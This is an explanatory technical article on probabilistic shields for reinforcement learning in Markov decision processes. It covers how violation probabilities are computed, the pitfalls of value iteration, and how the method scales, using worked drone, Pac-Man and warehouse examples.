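# Probabilistic shields for Markov decision processes with violation-probability thresholds

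## What is a probabilistic shield?

A probabilistic shield is a program that checks a learning agent's actions before they take effect and blocks any action whose computed probability of leading to a safety violation is too high. The agent might control a drone, a warehouse robot or a video game character. The shield uses its own mathematical model of the agent's surroundings and can run during and after training. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, and is mainly used in reinforcement learning.

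### Reinforcement learning and unsafe exploration

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the current state of its environment at each step, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many episodes it learns a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible on average. At the start the agent does not know what its actions do, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Much of this exploration is random. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, for example, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) trained a Pac-Man agent that chose actions at random 5 percent of the time.

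A drone that tries a random move near a building may be destroyed. Penalising crashes in the reward teaches the agent to avoid them only after it has crashed. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even an agent that has stopped exploring, and only does what has worked best so far, may still choose an unsafe action. Some researchers reshape the reward, and others add a separate penalty that the agent must keep low. Shielding leaves the agent's objective unchanged and blocks unsafe actions as they come up. It can therefore offer a formal guarantee from the first training step, provided that the shield's model of the world is right.

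### Markov decision processes and bad states

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of available actions in each state, and a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For reinforcement learning, the model also includes a reward for each state and action.

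Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a drone that delivers a package across a city in a southwest wind. They divide the map into cells, with numbered columns and lettered rows, and each cell is a state. In the part of the model they draw, the drone can fly north or east. If it chooses north in cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p, and the wind pushes it diagonally into 5B with probability 1 − p. Cells 5A and 5B contain a building.

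A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's next action. Its choices may be random and may depend on the whole history of the run as well as the current state. Once the policy is fixed, every random event in the environment and every random choice by the policy has a known probability, so the probability that the drone ever reaches a given cell is a definite number.

Safety properties state that something bad never happens. "The drone never hits a building" and "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" are both safety properties, because a finite stretch of flight is enough to prove a violation. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is not, since no finite flight proves that the drone will never arrive.

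Some safety properties depend on the past. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues describe a water tank whose inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The water level alone is not enough to determine whether closing the valve now would break this rule. The standard solution is to write the rule as a small automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks the relevant history, and form its product with the model. Each state of the product records both the water level and the recent valve settings. Every safety property can then be expressed as a requirement never to reach a bad state.

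### The classical shield

A classical shield allows an action only if the agent can be certain of avoiding bad states afterwards. To build one, Könighofer and colleagues delete the probabilities from the MDP and treat the environment as an opponent. For example, if the drone picks north in 4A, the opponent then picks whether it lands in 4B or 5B. The result is a safety game, which the agent wins if play never reaches a bad state.

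An algorithm solves this game by working backwards from the set of bad states. In each round, it adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the opponent has a reply that leads into the set. It stops when there are no more states to add, and the added states are the dangerous ones. Cell 4A joins the set in the first round, because the opponent can answer both north and east by pushing the drone into 5B. The second round adds cells from which the opponent can force a collision in two steps, the third adds those where it needs three, and so on. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game graph.

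The states that never join the set make up the winning region. In each of these states, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the region whatever the opponent does. The classical shield allows all such actions and no others.

This backward search lets a shield intervene long before anything looks wrong. The water tank holds 100 litres, and an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. The game used to compute this shield has only 602 states, which are 100 water levels times six automaton states, plus two states that mark the end of the game.

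Classical shields have two strong guarantees. An agent that starts in the winning region never reaches a bad state. The shield is also as permissive as possible, meaning that it never blocks an agent whose policy already satisfies the absolute safety requirement (Heck, Macák and colleagues, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, 2026). Alshiekh and colleagues prove a similar result for a shield built from an approximate model of the environment. For every action this shield blocks, there is some environment consistent with the model in which no later choices can bring the probability of a violation back to zero after that action.

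### Why certainty is too much to ask

Treating any nonzero probability of collision as unsafe is very strict in a random environment. Suppose the gust in cell 4A has a probability of one in a million. A drone that flies north then almost always reaches 4B, while one that flies east always hits the building. The safety game treats the two actions alike, because each leaves the opponent a reply that ends in a collision. Since 4A counts as dangerous, cells that lead to it may become dangerous too, so even this rare gust can close off airspace several cells away from the building.

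Heck and colleagues observe that a classical shield may block most actions in a model where small risks are everywhere. There may also be no safe action at all. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors and actuators, which fail rarely but sometimes with catastrophic results. If the model allows a sensor to fail at any step, the opponent in the safety game can make it fail at every step, and few systems would remain safe under those conditions.

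Leaving the rare failures out of the model restores the winning region, but the guarantee then doesn't cover those failures, which may be exactly the events that worry the designer. Jansen and colleagues add that a learning agent under an absolute restriction may explore too little of its environment to learn how it works.

The worst-case view is still useful when there is too little data to estimate probabilities, because it doesn't need them, and when the environment contains a real adversary. Könighofer and colleagues also accept that some safety-critical applications need an absolute guarantee, even if it is conservative. Where an absolute guarantee is impossible, though, the designer needs a way to distinguish an accident with a one-in-a-million chance of happening from one that is certain to happen.

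### The probabilistic shield

A probabilistic shield makes this distinction by keeping the probabilities in the model. An action's risk in a given state is the probability of reaching a bad state after taking it, if every later action is the safest one. Probabilistic model checking, a family of algorithms that compute how likely an MDP is to satisfy a property over time, calculates this risk, usually looking only a fixed number of steps ahead. The shield allows actions with acceptable risk and blocks the rest. Könighofer and colleagues accept a risk if it does not exceed a fixed threshold, while Jansen and colleagues compare it with the risk of the safest action in the same state. A shield with a fixed threshold also needs a fallback for states in which every action is too risky. In such states, for example, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement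 Learning* (2026) allows only actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one available.

In cell 4A, with a one-step lookahead, moving north has a risk of one in a million and moving east has a risk of 1. A threshold of one in a thousand therefore allows north and blocks east.

The risk is calculated as if every later action is the safest one. A low risk therefore means that a safe continuation exists, but the agent may not follow it. The agent can take one acceptable risk after another, and Heck and colleagues stress that standard probabilistic shields do not, by themselves, keep the probability of a violation over the whole run below a chosen limit.

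### Pre-shields and post-shields

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then replaces it if it is forbidden. In cell 4A, with the threshold above, a pre-shield would offer the drone only north. A post-shield would step in only if the drone chose east, and would send it north instead. Alshiekh and colleagues called the two designs "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding.

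Heck and colleagues show how to convert a post-shield into a pre-shield and vice versa. The pre-shield built from a post-shield lists all the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. The post-shield built from a pre-shield leaves every listed choice unchanged and replaces any other choice with one that uses only the safest actions, meaning those that do not raise the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state.

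Their definitions also cover agents that choose at random. Such an agent chooses a probability distribution over actions, say 70 percent north and 30 percent east. If the shield rejects the distribution, it keeps only the safest actions and scales up their probabilities until they sum to one. If the distribution included none of the safest actions, the shield gives each of them equal probability.

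In practice, the choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield often depends on the learning algorithm. A pre-shield needs an algorithm that can take a list of forbidden actions as input. Könighofer and colleagues note that such "masked" versions exist for several common methods, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, both of which train neural networks to choose actions. A post-shield requires less of the agent and, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out, works even with a policy that no longer learns. It does need a rule for replacing forbidden actions. They suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. Both designs change what the agent experiences in training, which affects how it learns.

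### Why the shield can ignore the reward

Whether the drone hits a building depends on where it is, where it flies and what the wind does, but not on the package's destination or the temperature. Könighofer and colleagues therefore remove features like the last two from the shield's model, even though the agent may need them to do its job well.

Leaving the reward out of the model can make it much smaller. In the Pac-Man game that Jansen and colleagues study, the agent scores points for eating dots, so a model that includes the reward must record which dots remain. Each additional dot doubles the number of combinations. A model for a shield against being caught can ignore the dots and include only the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and how the ghosts tend to move.

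Because the shield is computed without the reward, a designer can also change the agent's task without computing a new shield, as long as the dynamics and the definition of a bad state stay the same. However, the shield does not account for large gains that might justify a small risk, so it may block the only quick route to the target as readily as a pointless detour past a wall. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that shielding can lead to suboptimal policies and argue that designers should consider safety and performance together when deciding how strict to make a shield.

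### Where the idea came from

Shields began in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) proposed them to protect circuits that are too complex to verify in full. Its example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a phase before green switches from one road to the other. The controller may also handle pedestrian buttons, traffic sensors and synchronisation with other lights, but a shield on its output needs to enforce only these three rules. Bloem and colleagues required that the controller and shield together always satisfy the rules, and that the shield change the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible. Later work on shields kept both requirements.

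Alshiekh and colleagues then brought the shield to reinforcement learning. Their 2017 preprint covers both pre-shields and post-shields, while the 2018 conference version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* presents only the post-shield. In both, the shield's model includes what the environment can do but not how likely each outcome is. Jansen and colleagues added these probabilities and introduced the term "probabilistic shield" in a paper they first posted in 2018 and published in 2020. They credit Bouton and colleagues with independently developing a similar approach for autonomous driving in 2019.

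The underlying idea predates the name. Könighofer and colleagues relate shields to supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham set out in the 1980s. In that theory, a high-level controller disables certain actions of the controllers below it. Könighofer and colleagues also mention Fulton and Platzer, who independently developed a related method that uses a theorem prover to justify a learning agent's actions. More recently, *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) applied probabilistic shields to automated valet parking in a realistic simulator, where a car has to avoid pedestrians in a parking lot.

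## How is the violation probability of an action computed?

A shield uses two probabilities to make its decisions. The safest value, V(s), is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from state s that any policy can achieve. The action risk, Q(s, a), is the probability of reaching a bad state after taking action a in state s, assuming that every later action is the safest one. Both depend on the horizon h, the number of future steps over which a violation counts, and are written Vₕ(s) and Qₕ(s, a) for a given h.

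### The recursion

The calculation starts with no steps left and works towards longer horizons. At horizon 0, only an agent that is already in a bad state has violated anything, so V₀(s) is 1 if s is bad and 0 otherwise. Each longer horizon then takes two operations:

Qₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vₕ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′

Vₕ(s) = the minimum of Qₕ(s, a) over all actions a available in s

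In bad states, Vₕ is 1 for every h. The first line averages the lowest violation probabilities achievable from the possible next states, weighted by how likely each state is. The horizon drops by one because the action uses one step. The second line picks the action with the lowest violation probability.

In cell 4A of the delivery drone's map, for example, the risk of flying north is p · Vₕ₋₁(4B) + (1 − p), where 1 − p is the probability that the wind pushes the drone into a building. Könighofer and colleagues note that the whole calculation's running time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) use an equivalent recursion to compute the highest probability of staying safe for h steps, which is one minus the risk.

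### A worked example

Consider a drone that patrols a city and never lands. Its model has three states: open air, a gap between two buildings, and crashed, which is the only bad state.

In open air, the drone can hover or enter the gap. Hovering keeps it in open air with probability 0.99, and a gust throws it against a wall with probability 0.01. Entering the gap always succeeds. In the gap, the drone can retreat or fly on. Retreating brings it back to open air with probability 0.9 and ends in a crash with probability 0.1. Flying on leaves it in the gap with probability 0.5 and ends in a crash with probability 0.5.

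At horizon 1, only an immediate crash counts. In the open, hovering has a risk of 0.01 and entering the gap 0, so V₁(open) = 0. In the gap, retreating has a risk of 0.1 and flying on 0.5, so V₁(gap) = 0.1.

These values feed into horizon 2:

Q₂(open, hover) = 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.01

Q₂(open, enter) = 1 · 0.1 = 0.1

Q₂(gap, retreat) = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.1

Q₂(gap, fly on) = 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.55

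The minimum in each state gives V₂(open) = 0.01 and V₂(gap) = 0.1. A third round works the same way.

| State and action | Risk at horizon 1 | Risk at horizon 2 | Risk at horizon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open air, hover | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| Open air, enter the gap | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gap, retreat | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| Gap, fly on | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Entering the gap looks like the drone's safest action over one step, but over two steps it is ten times as risky as hovering, because the drone then has to act inside the gap. A longer horizon never lowers the risk, since every violation within two steps is also a violation within three.

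### Best-case and worst-case later choices

By taking a minimum, the recursion assumes that the drone chooses the safest available action at every later step. Entering the gap has a risk of 0.1 at horizon 3 because the safest course afterwards is to retreat and then avoid further risk. If the drone instead flies on twice after entering, it crashes with probability 0.75.

Jansen and colleagues consider a more cautious valuation, in which every later action is the most dangerous one available. The recursion is the same except that a maximum replaces the minimum. In the example, the two valuations differ greatly at horizon 3.

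| State and action | Safest later choices | Most dangerous later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Open air, hover | 0.0199 | 0.505 |
| Open air, enter the gap | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Gap, retreat | 0.109 | 0.55 |
| Gap, fly on | 0.55 | 0.875 |

If an action's worst-case value is 0.15, the probability of a crash within the horizon is at most 0.15 whatever the agent does next. But few actions have such a low worst-case value. With a threshold of 0.15, a shield that uses the best-case values allows hovering, entering and retreating, and blocks only flying on. A shield that uses the worst-case values blocks all four actions, so the drone has no allowed action in either state. Jansen and colleagues argue against the worst-case valuation because it can leave the agent without any action and may restrict the agent too much.

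The worst-case figures also include accidents that a shield would prevent. The value of 0.505 for hovering is the violation probability if the drone hovers, enters the gap and then flies on. The best-case shield with a threshold of 0.15 would block that last action.

The best-case valuation assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action, which the agent can always do. Jansen and colleagues prove this for their shield, which compares each action with the safest one in the same state. Because the shield never blocks the safest action, the agent can still follow the safest course at every later step, and values computed without the shield remain correct once it is in place. Probabilistic shields normally use the best case for this reason.

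### Why the horizon is usually finite

In the example, the safest plan from open air is to hover until the last step and then enter the gap, where nothing more can happen before the horizon ends. The lowest achievable risk over a horizon of h steps is therefore 1 − 0.99ʰ⁻¹, which is about 0.63 for 100 steps and 0.99 for 500, and approaches 1 as h grows.

Over unlimited time, all four actions have a risk of exactly 1, so no threshold can separate hovering from flying on, which crashes the drone half the time. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an event with a tiny probability at every step eventually happens with probability 1. A probabilistic shield with an unlimited horizon would therefore be almost as conservative as a classical shield, unless the model lets the agent reach permanent safety, for instance by landing.

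Jansen and colleagues add a second reason for using a short horizon. Their model only approximates the real environment, and its errors accumulate as the horizon grows. A short horizon also reduces the number of states the calculation must cover.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. They used a horizon of 20 steps in an experiment with a drone in variable wind. Jansen and colleagues used 10 steps for Pac-Man.

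The violation probability does not include dangers beyond the lookahead horizon. In Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments with three and four ghosts, a ten-step lookahead could not prevent the ghosts from encircling Pac-Man for long enough to let him finish the game. Encirclement happens slowly, and by the time capture is less than ten steps away, every remaining move may be dangerous. With the shield, the agent won 84 percent of its training games against one ghost in a small maze but only 7 percent against three ghosts in a larger one.

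### Counting down and looking ahead again

Two shields with the same horizon can use it in different ways. In a mission of fixed length, the horizon can shrink by one after each action. For a three-step patrol, the shield uses the horizon-3 risks for the first action, the horizon-2 risks for the second and the horizon-1 risks for the last, so it needs a separate set of values for each number of steps left. Entering the gap on the last step then has a risk of 0, which is correct because the patrol ends before the drone has to get out. The starting value, 0.0199, is the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve over the whole patrol.

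Alternatively, the shield can restart the lookahead at every step with the same length h, as Jansen and colleagues and Tappler and colleagues do. It then needs only one set of values and no fixed end time, which suits an agent that runs indefinitely. However, each risk covers only the next h steps, and the agent may take another risky action long before those steps are over.

A restarted lookahead that is too short can repeat the same error at each restart. A one-step lookahead assigns a risk of 0 to entering the gap whenever the drone is in open air. A drone that always takes the safest action by this measure will enter, retreat and enter again. Its probability of crashing within 20 steps is 0.65, compared with 0.18 for a drone that only hovers. A two-step lookahead corrects the error in this model, but in a larger model the designer may not know how many steps are enough.

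### What the model checker does

Designers usually compute V with a probabilistic model checker instead of programming the recursion themselves. The two best-known model checkers are PRISM and Storm. The designer describes the MDP in a modelling language, labels the bad states and enters a query. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write these queries. The query for V is `Pmin=? [F "crashed"]`, which computes the lowest probability, over all policies, of eventually reaching a state labelled "crashed". The tool can return this probability for every state at once. One more weighted average for each action then gives Q.

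With a finite horizon, the tool runs the recursion h times and is finished. The result is exact apart from rounding.

An unlimited horizon has no last round, but some shields need one. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, limit the probability that the agent ever reaches a bad state. The safest values then have to satisfy an equation in which V appears on both sides:

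V(s) = the minimum over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), with V(s) = 1 in bad states

This equation can have more than one solution. For a drone that has landed for good, it reduces to V(landed) = V(landed), which any probability satisfies. The correct solution is the smallest one, so V(landed) is 0.

There are three standard ways to find them:

- **Linear programming** treats the value of each state as an unknown. It fixes the unknown at 1 in bad states and at 0 in states from which the agent can avoid bad states with certainty. In every other state, the unknown may be at most the weighted average over the next states, for each action. The largest values that meet all these conditions are the safest values.
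- **Policy iteration** starts with some policy and computes its violation probabilities. It then switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats this until no switch helps.
- **Value iteration** runs the finite-horizon recursion for longer and longer horizons until the values almost stop changing.

Linear programming takes polynomial time in theory, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe it as inefficient in practice. Most tools rely on value iteration because it is fast and handles large models, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021). Volk and colleagues used Storm to compute the highest probability of winning a children's board game with about 22,500 states. Value iteration took 0.015 seconds and policy iteration took 0.24 seconds, and their answers agreed to six decimal places.

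### Why value iteration can stop too early

Value iteration usually stops once no state's value has changed by more than a chosen precision since the previous round. Storm's default precision is one in a million. But a small change in the last round does not guarantee that the changes from further rounds would be small in total.

Suppose a drone's only action is to hover. At each step it crashes with probability one in ten million, lands safely with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Since crashing and landing are equally likely, the probability that it eventually crashes is 0.5. The first round of value iteration raises the estimated crash probability from 0 to one in ten million. This change is smaller than one in a million, so the algorithm stops and reports a risk of one in ten million.

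In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) produced the same kind of error in the model checkers PRISM and Storm, using a small MDP in which the correct probability is 0.75. With the precision set to one in a million, both tools returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the precision. A setting of one in a hundred million gave 0.7497. The output doesn't show how far off either answer is. Quatmann and Katoen add that the problem affects practical benchmarks too. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers offered nothing better until about a decade ago.

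Stopping value iteration early understates the risk, because each round computes the risk over a finite number of steps, which is never more than the risk over unlimited time. The shield may then allow an action that it should block. Overstating the risk is safer, since the shield may block an acceptable action, but this only limits the agent's freedom. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore build their shield on an upper bound, and Könighofer and colleagues call for upper bounds wherever the exact probabilities are too hard to compute.

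### Bounding the error

Sound variants of value iteration approach the true value from both sides, so they can tell how large the remaining error is.

Interval iteration runs two copies of the recursion. One starts with 0 in every undecided state and rises, while the other starts with 1 and falls. The true value always lies between them. When the gap is smaller than twice the desired precision, the midpoint is within that precision of the true value.

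If the drone's landed state started with a value of 1 in the upper copy, it would stay at 1, because its next state is always itself. The tool therefore first searches the model for states from which the agent can avoid bad states with certainty, and sets their values to 0. These states are the winning region of the classical shield.

The guarantee can take many rounds to reach. Interval iteration needed about 300,000 rounds for Quatmann and Katoen's small MDP and would need about 66 million for the hovering drone at a precision of one in a million.

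Quatmann and Katoen propose a faster method called sound value iteration. It splits the violation probability into the probability of a violation within the first k steps and the probability of a violation after that. Ordinary value iteration computes the first part. For the second, the method also tracks the probability that the outcome is still undecided after k steps, then bounds the probability that an undecided run ends in a violation.

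For example, after one step, the hovering drone has a one in ten million chance of having crashed and the same chance of having landed, so half of the decided cases are crashes. If the drone is still hovering, it is back where it started, so half of the undecided cases will also end in a crash. The method therefore gives the exact answer, 0.5, after one round. When a model has several undecided states, the proportion of bad outcomes differs between them, and the method uses the highest and lowest proportions as its bounds. In an MDP, the choice of actions also requires care. On Quatmann and Katoen's benchmarks, the method was about 20 percent faster on average.

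A third variant, introduced in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), first runs ordinary value iteration until it seems to have converged. It then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and tests the guess by applying the recursion to it. If no state's value goes up, the guess is a valid upper bound. Otherwise, the algorithm iterates further and tries again. This can take many attempts on difficult models, where the other two variants may be faster. In *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (2026), Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compared the main algorithms on three sets of benchmarks and found value iteration, including the optimistic variant, to be a sensible default.

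Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require their bound to pass the test that confirms an upper bound, so that their shield can always offer the agent an action. When the bound passes, every state has at least one action whose average bound over the next states is no higher than the state's own bound. The researchers computed such bounds with interval iteration for several environments, including a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states.

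A shield that compares Q with V, such as the one by Jansen and colleagues, needs a lower bound as well as an upper bound if it uses an unlimited horizon. Overestimating V makes the safest action look riskier than it is, which lets other actions pass the test too easily. It is therefore cautious to use an upper bound for Q and a lower bound for V, both of which interval iteration provides.

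## How can the probabilities be computed for large environments?

The recursion's running time grows linearly with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things that move. Pac-Man and four ghosts in a maze with 250 positions can be arranged in 250⁵, or about 10¹², ways. Storing one eight-byte number for each arrangement would take about 8 terabytes. Jansen and colleagues handled a maze of this scale on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory by leaving out everything that does not affect safety and splitting the remaining work into many small calculations.

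### From a map to an MDP

The construction starts with an arena, a directed graph whose nodes are positions and whose edges are the possible moves between them. In a warehouse, for example, the nodes are crossings and the edges are corridors. Jansen and colleagues call everything else that moves in the arena an adversary, even if it isn't hostile. In their warehouse, the adversaries are forklifts delivering their own packages.

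The next step is to estimate how each adversary moves. Jansen and colleagues observe it in small arenas and count its choices. Counting separately for every position of the agent would take too much data, so they divide the map into zones as seen from the adversary, such as near or far and north or south. They assume that the adversary behaves in the same way wherever the agent is within a zone. If h(e, c) is the number of times the adversary took edge e while the agent was in zone c, the estimated probability of taking e from position v is

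B(v, c)(e) = h(e, c) / Σ h(e′, c), summed over all edges e′ that leave v

Suppose a ghost at a junction went north 30 times and east 10 times while Pac-Man was in a certain zone. The model then gives these moves probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A move the ghost never made gets a probability of 0, so the shield treats it as impossible. Jansen and colleagues mention the softmax function as an alternative, which would give every move a probability above 0.

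They collect observations until they are confident that more data would barely change the estimates. Because the zones describe relative positions, a model learned in a small maze also works in a larger one.

The last step combines the arena and the behaviour models into what Jansen and colleagues call the safety-relevant MDP. Each state records the positions of the agent and the adversaries and whose turn it is. On its turn, the agent chooses an edge and moves along it with certainty. On an adversary's turn, the adversary moves at random according to its behaviour model. Only the states in which it is the agent's turn, called decision states, need a shield, because there is nothing to choose in the others.

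This MDP leaves out everything that affects only the reward, so it has roughly 10¹² states for the classic Pac-Man maze, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the full model. The full model is larger by a factor of 10³⁸, about what 126 dots would contribute.

### Cutting the calculation into pieces

A model with 10¹² states is still far too large to check at once. But with a ten-step horizon, only states reachable within ten steps of a decision can affect it. Jansen and colleagues therefore run the model checker Storm separately for each decision state, on a model that contains only those reachable states.

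This piecewise construction is valid because shielding one state does not change the values in any other. The pieces overlap, so Storm may evaluate the same situation many times, but each piece fits in memory and several processor cores can work on different pieces at once.

Two further reductions remove adversaries and decisions from the calculation:

- **Distant adversaries.** An adversary that cannot reach the agent within the horizon adds nothing to the risk, so the model can omit it. This does not change the result.
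- **Uncritical states.** The designer can compute the shield only where accidents are likely and leave the agent unshielded elsewhere. This does reduce protection. In the warehouse, where forklifts crowd around the exit, the agent completed 16 percent of its training episodes successfully without a shield, 31 percent with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit and 71 percent with a shield at the nearest eight. Shielding still more crossings made little difference.

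Jansen and colleagues report checking many models of about a million states each. They measured the following construction times for Pac-Man on a single core.

| Maze size | Ghosts | Model-checking calls | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 |

Computing the probabilities for the largest maze reportedly took about six hours. Running four cores in parallel could cut this to about an hour and a half. The average call took between 0.07 and 0.18 seconds in every maze, so the total time depended mainly on the number of calls.

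Even so, 269,426 calls are very few for a maze with four ghosts and about 10¹² states. The number is this low because a further shortcut computes the risk from one ghost at a time. With 250 positions, there are only 62,500 ways to place Pac-Man and a single ghost.

### One adversary at a time

Jansen and colleagues argue that crashing into one adversary is stochastically independent of crashing into the others. They compute the agent's risk from each adversary as if it were the only one, then combine the results using the inclusion-exclusion principle. For two adversaries, A and B, this gives

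Q(s, a) = Q_A(s, a) + Q_B(s, a) − Q_A(s, a) · Q_B(s, a)

The last term corrects for double-counting the cases in which both would hit the agent. If the separate risks are 0.1 and 0.2, the combined risk is 0.28.

The formula works for a fixed sequence of moves by the agent. However, each separate risk is calculated by assuming that the agent will later take the safest actions, and the safest actions against A may not be the safest against B. The analysis of this problem in the rest of this subsection is the author's own, not Jansen and colleagues'.

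Suppose an action takes the agent to a fork where it must go left, where A is certain to hit it, or right, where B is certain to hit it. If the model includes only A, the lowest risk is 0 because the agent can go right, and if it includes only B, the lowest risk is also 0 because the agent can go left. Combining these values by inclusion-exclusion gives the action a risk of 0, but its true risk is 1 because the agent cannot go both ways.

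Once the agent is at the fork, the shortcut computes the risk correctly. Going left has a risk of 1 from A and 0 from B, which combine to 1, and going right has the same combined risk. But by then the agent can no longer avoid a violation. A stricter threshold would not have prevented this, because an action with a computed risk of 0 passes any threshold.

In Jansen and colleagues' model, the shortcut can understate the risk but never overstate it. Let S be the highest probability of avoiding both adversaries for a given number of steps, and let S_A and S_B be the highest probabilities of avoiding each one alone. With no steps left, S = S_A · S_B. Suppose S is at most S_A · S_B for some number of steps, and add one more step at the start. Whatever the agent does, A and B move independently in that step, because each one's behaviour depends only on its own position and the agent's. The average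 of S_A · S_B over their next positions is therefore the product of the two separate averages. Neither average can exceed the best value achievable against that adversary alone, so S is still at most S_A · S_B. The true risk, 1 − S, is therefore at least 1 − S_A · S_B, the value inclusion-exclusion gives.

The shortcut is exact when one course of action is safest against every adversary, for instance when the agent can retreat from all of them down the same corridor. It is also exact when only one adversary can reach the agent within the horizon. It understates the risk when escaping from one adversary means moving towards another.

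Encirclement is one such case, so the shortcut may have contributed to the Pac-Man failures that Jansen and colleagues blame on the short horizon. Their experiments do not separate the two causes.

The argument also assumes that the agent's own moves have deterministic outcomes. If a gust of wind can blow a drone into the path of both adversaries, the two collisions are not independent, and the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. For example, suppose a gust occurs with probability 0.5 and causes the drone to collide with both adversaries, and the drone is otherwise safe. The true risk is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.75. If the gust instead determines which of the two adversaries hits the drone, the formula still gives 0.75, but the true risk is 1.

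Modelling the two nearest adversaries together would correct the error at the fork, but the calculation would be much larger, since an agent and two adversaries have about 15.6 million possible arrangements in a maze with 250 positions. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also divides a model into parts and computes them in parallel, for agents that observe only part of the current state. Its method shares information about states and actions between the parts.

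### Building lookup tables with TEMPEST

Jansen and colleagues store the computed risks in a lookup table, which the shield reads whenever the agent has to decide. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that builds such tables automatically. The tool extends Storm and can produce both pre-shields and post-shields. It also accepts models in which parts of the environment behave randomly and others act as a worst-case opponent.

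The designer gives TEMPEST a model, a safety property, a horizon and a threshold, which is expressed as a probability of staying safe. One example uses a pre-shield with a threshold of 0.9 over 14 steps, which corresponds to an absolute threshold of 0.1 on the risk. TEMPEST runs value iteration on the model and writes out a table. For a pre-shield, the table lists the allowed actions in each state and their probabilities of staying safe. For a post-shield, it lists the action to carry out for each action the agent might choose.

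Pranger and colleagues tested the tool on warehouses with between 5,184 and 186,624 states. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran it on a laptop, using an unlimited horizon. Computing a shield took 0.15 seconds on average for a 5 × 5 grid with slippery tiles and 15.4 seconds for a 50 × 50 grid. Their largest table, for a car that can change speed and lane on a three-lane highway, had 232,216 entries and took 50 seconds to compute.

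A table of that size is difficult for a person to inspect, so Rieder and colleagues convert shields into decision trees. These trees find the allowed actions through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the nearest car is within a certain distance. A single tree for the highway shield has 555 nodes. The trees take advantage of the fact that many neighbouring states have the same allowed actions.

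### Computing risks while the agent moves

A precomputed table covers every state in the model, including many that the agent may never visit. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposes computing risks during execution instead, and only for decisions that may come next. The method does this in the time between decisions. For example, a service robot that has just entered a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end.

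As soon as the robot enters the corridor, the shield starts to prepare for the next crossing:

1. It builds a small MDP that begins with the current positions. The robot's path to the crossing is already fixed, so at first only the adversaries have choices to make. This gives a set of situations in which the robot might arrive, each with a probability.
2. It extends the MDP beyond the crossing by the chosen horizon.
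3. For each corridor the robot could take next, it computes the lowest violation probability, averaged over the possible arrival situations.
4. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky.

The small MDP contains all the adversaries together, so this method avoids the error at the fork.

However, averaging over arrival situations can hide a serious danger. Suppose an adversary has a 1 percent chance of turning into the left-hand corridor, where it would certainly hit the robot. Before the adversary moves, going left has a risk of 0.01. Afterwards, the risk is 1 if the adversary turned into the corridor and 0 if it didn't. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 that still used the old value would allow the robot to go left even if the adversary had turned into the corridor.

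Könighofer and colleagues therefore add an optional update. If there is enough time, the shield recalculates the risks whenever an adversary makes a decision. With value iteration this takes little computation, because the first calculation has already produced values for the situations that may follow, and the shield only needs to start from a different state.

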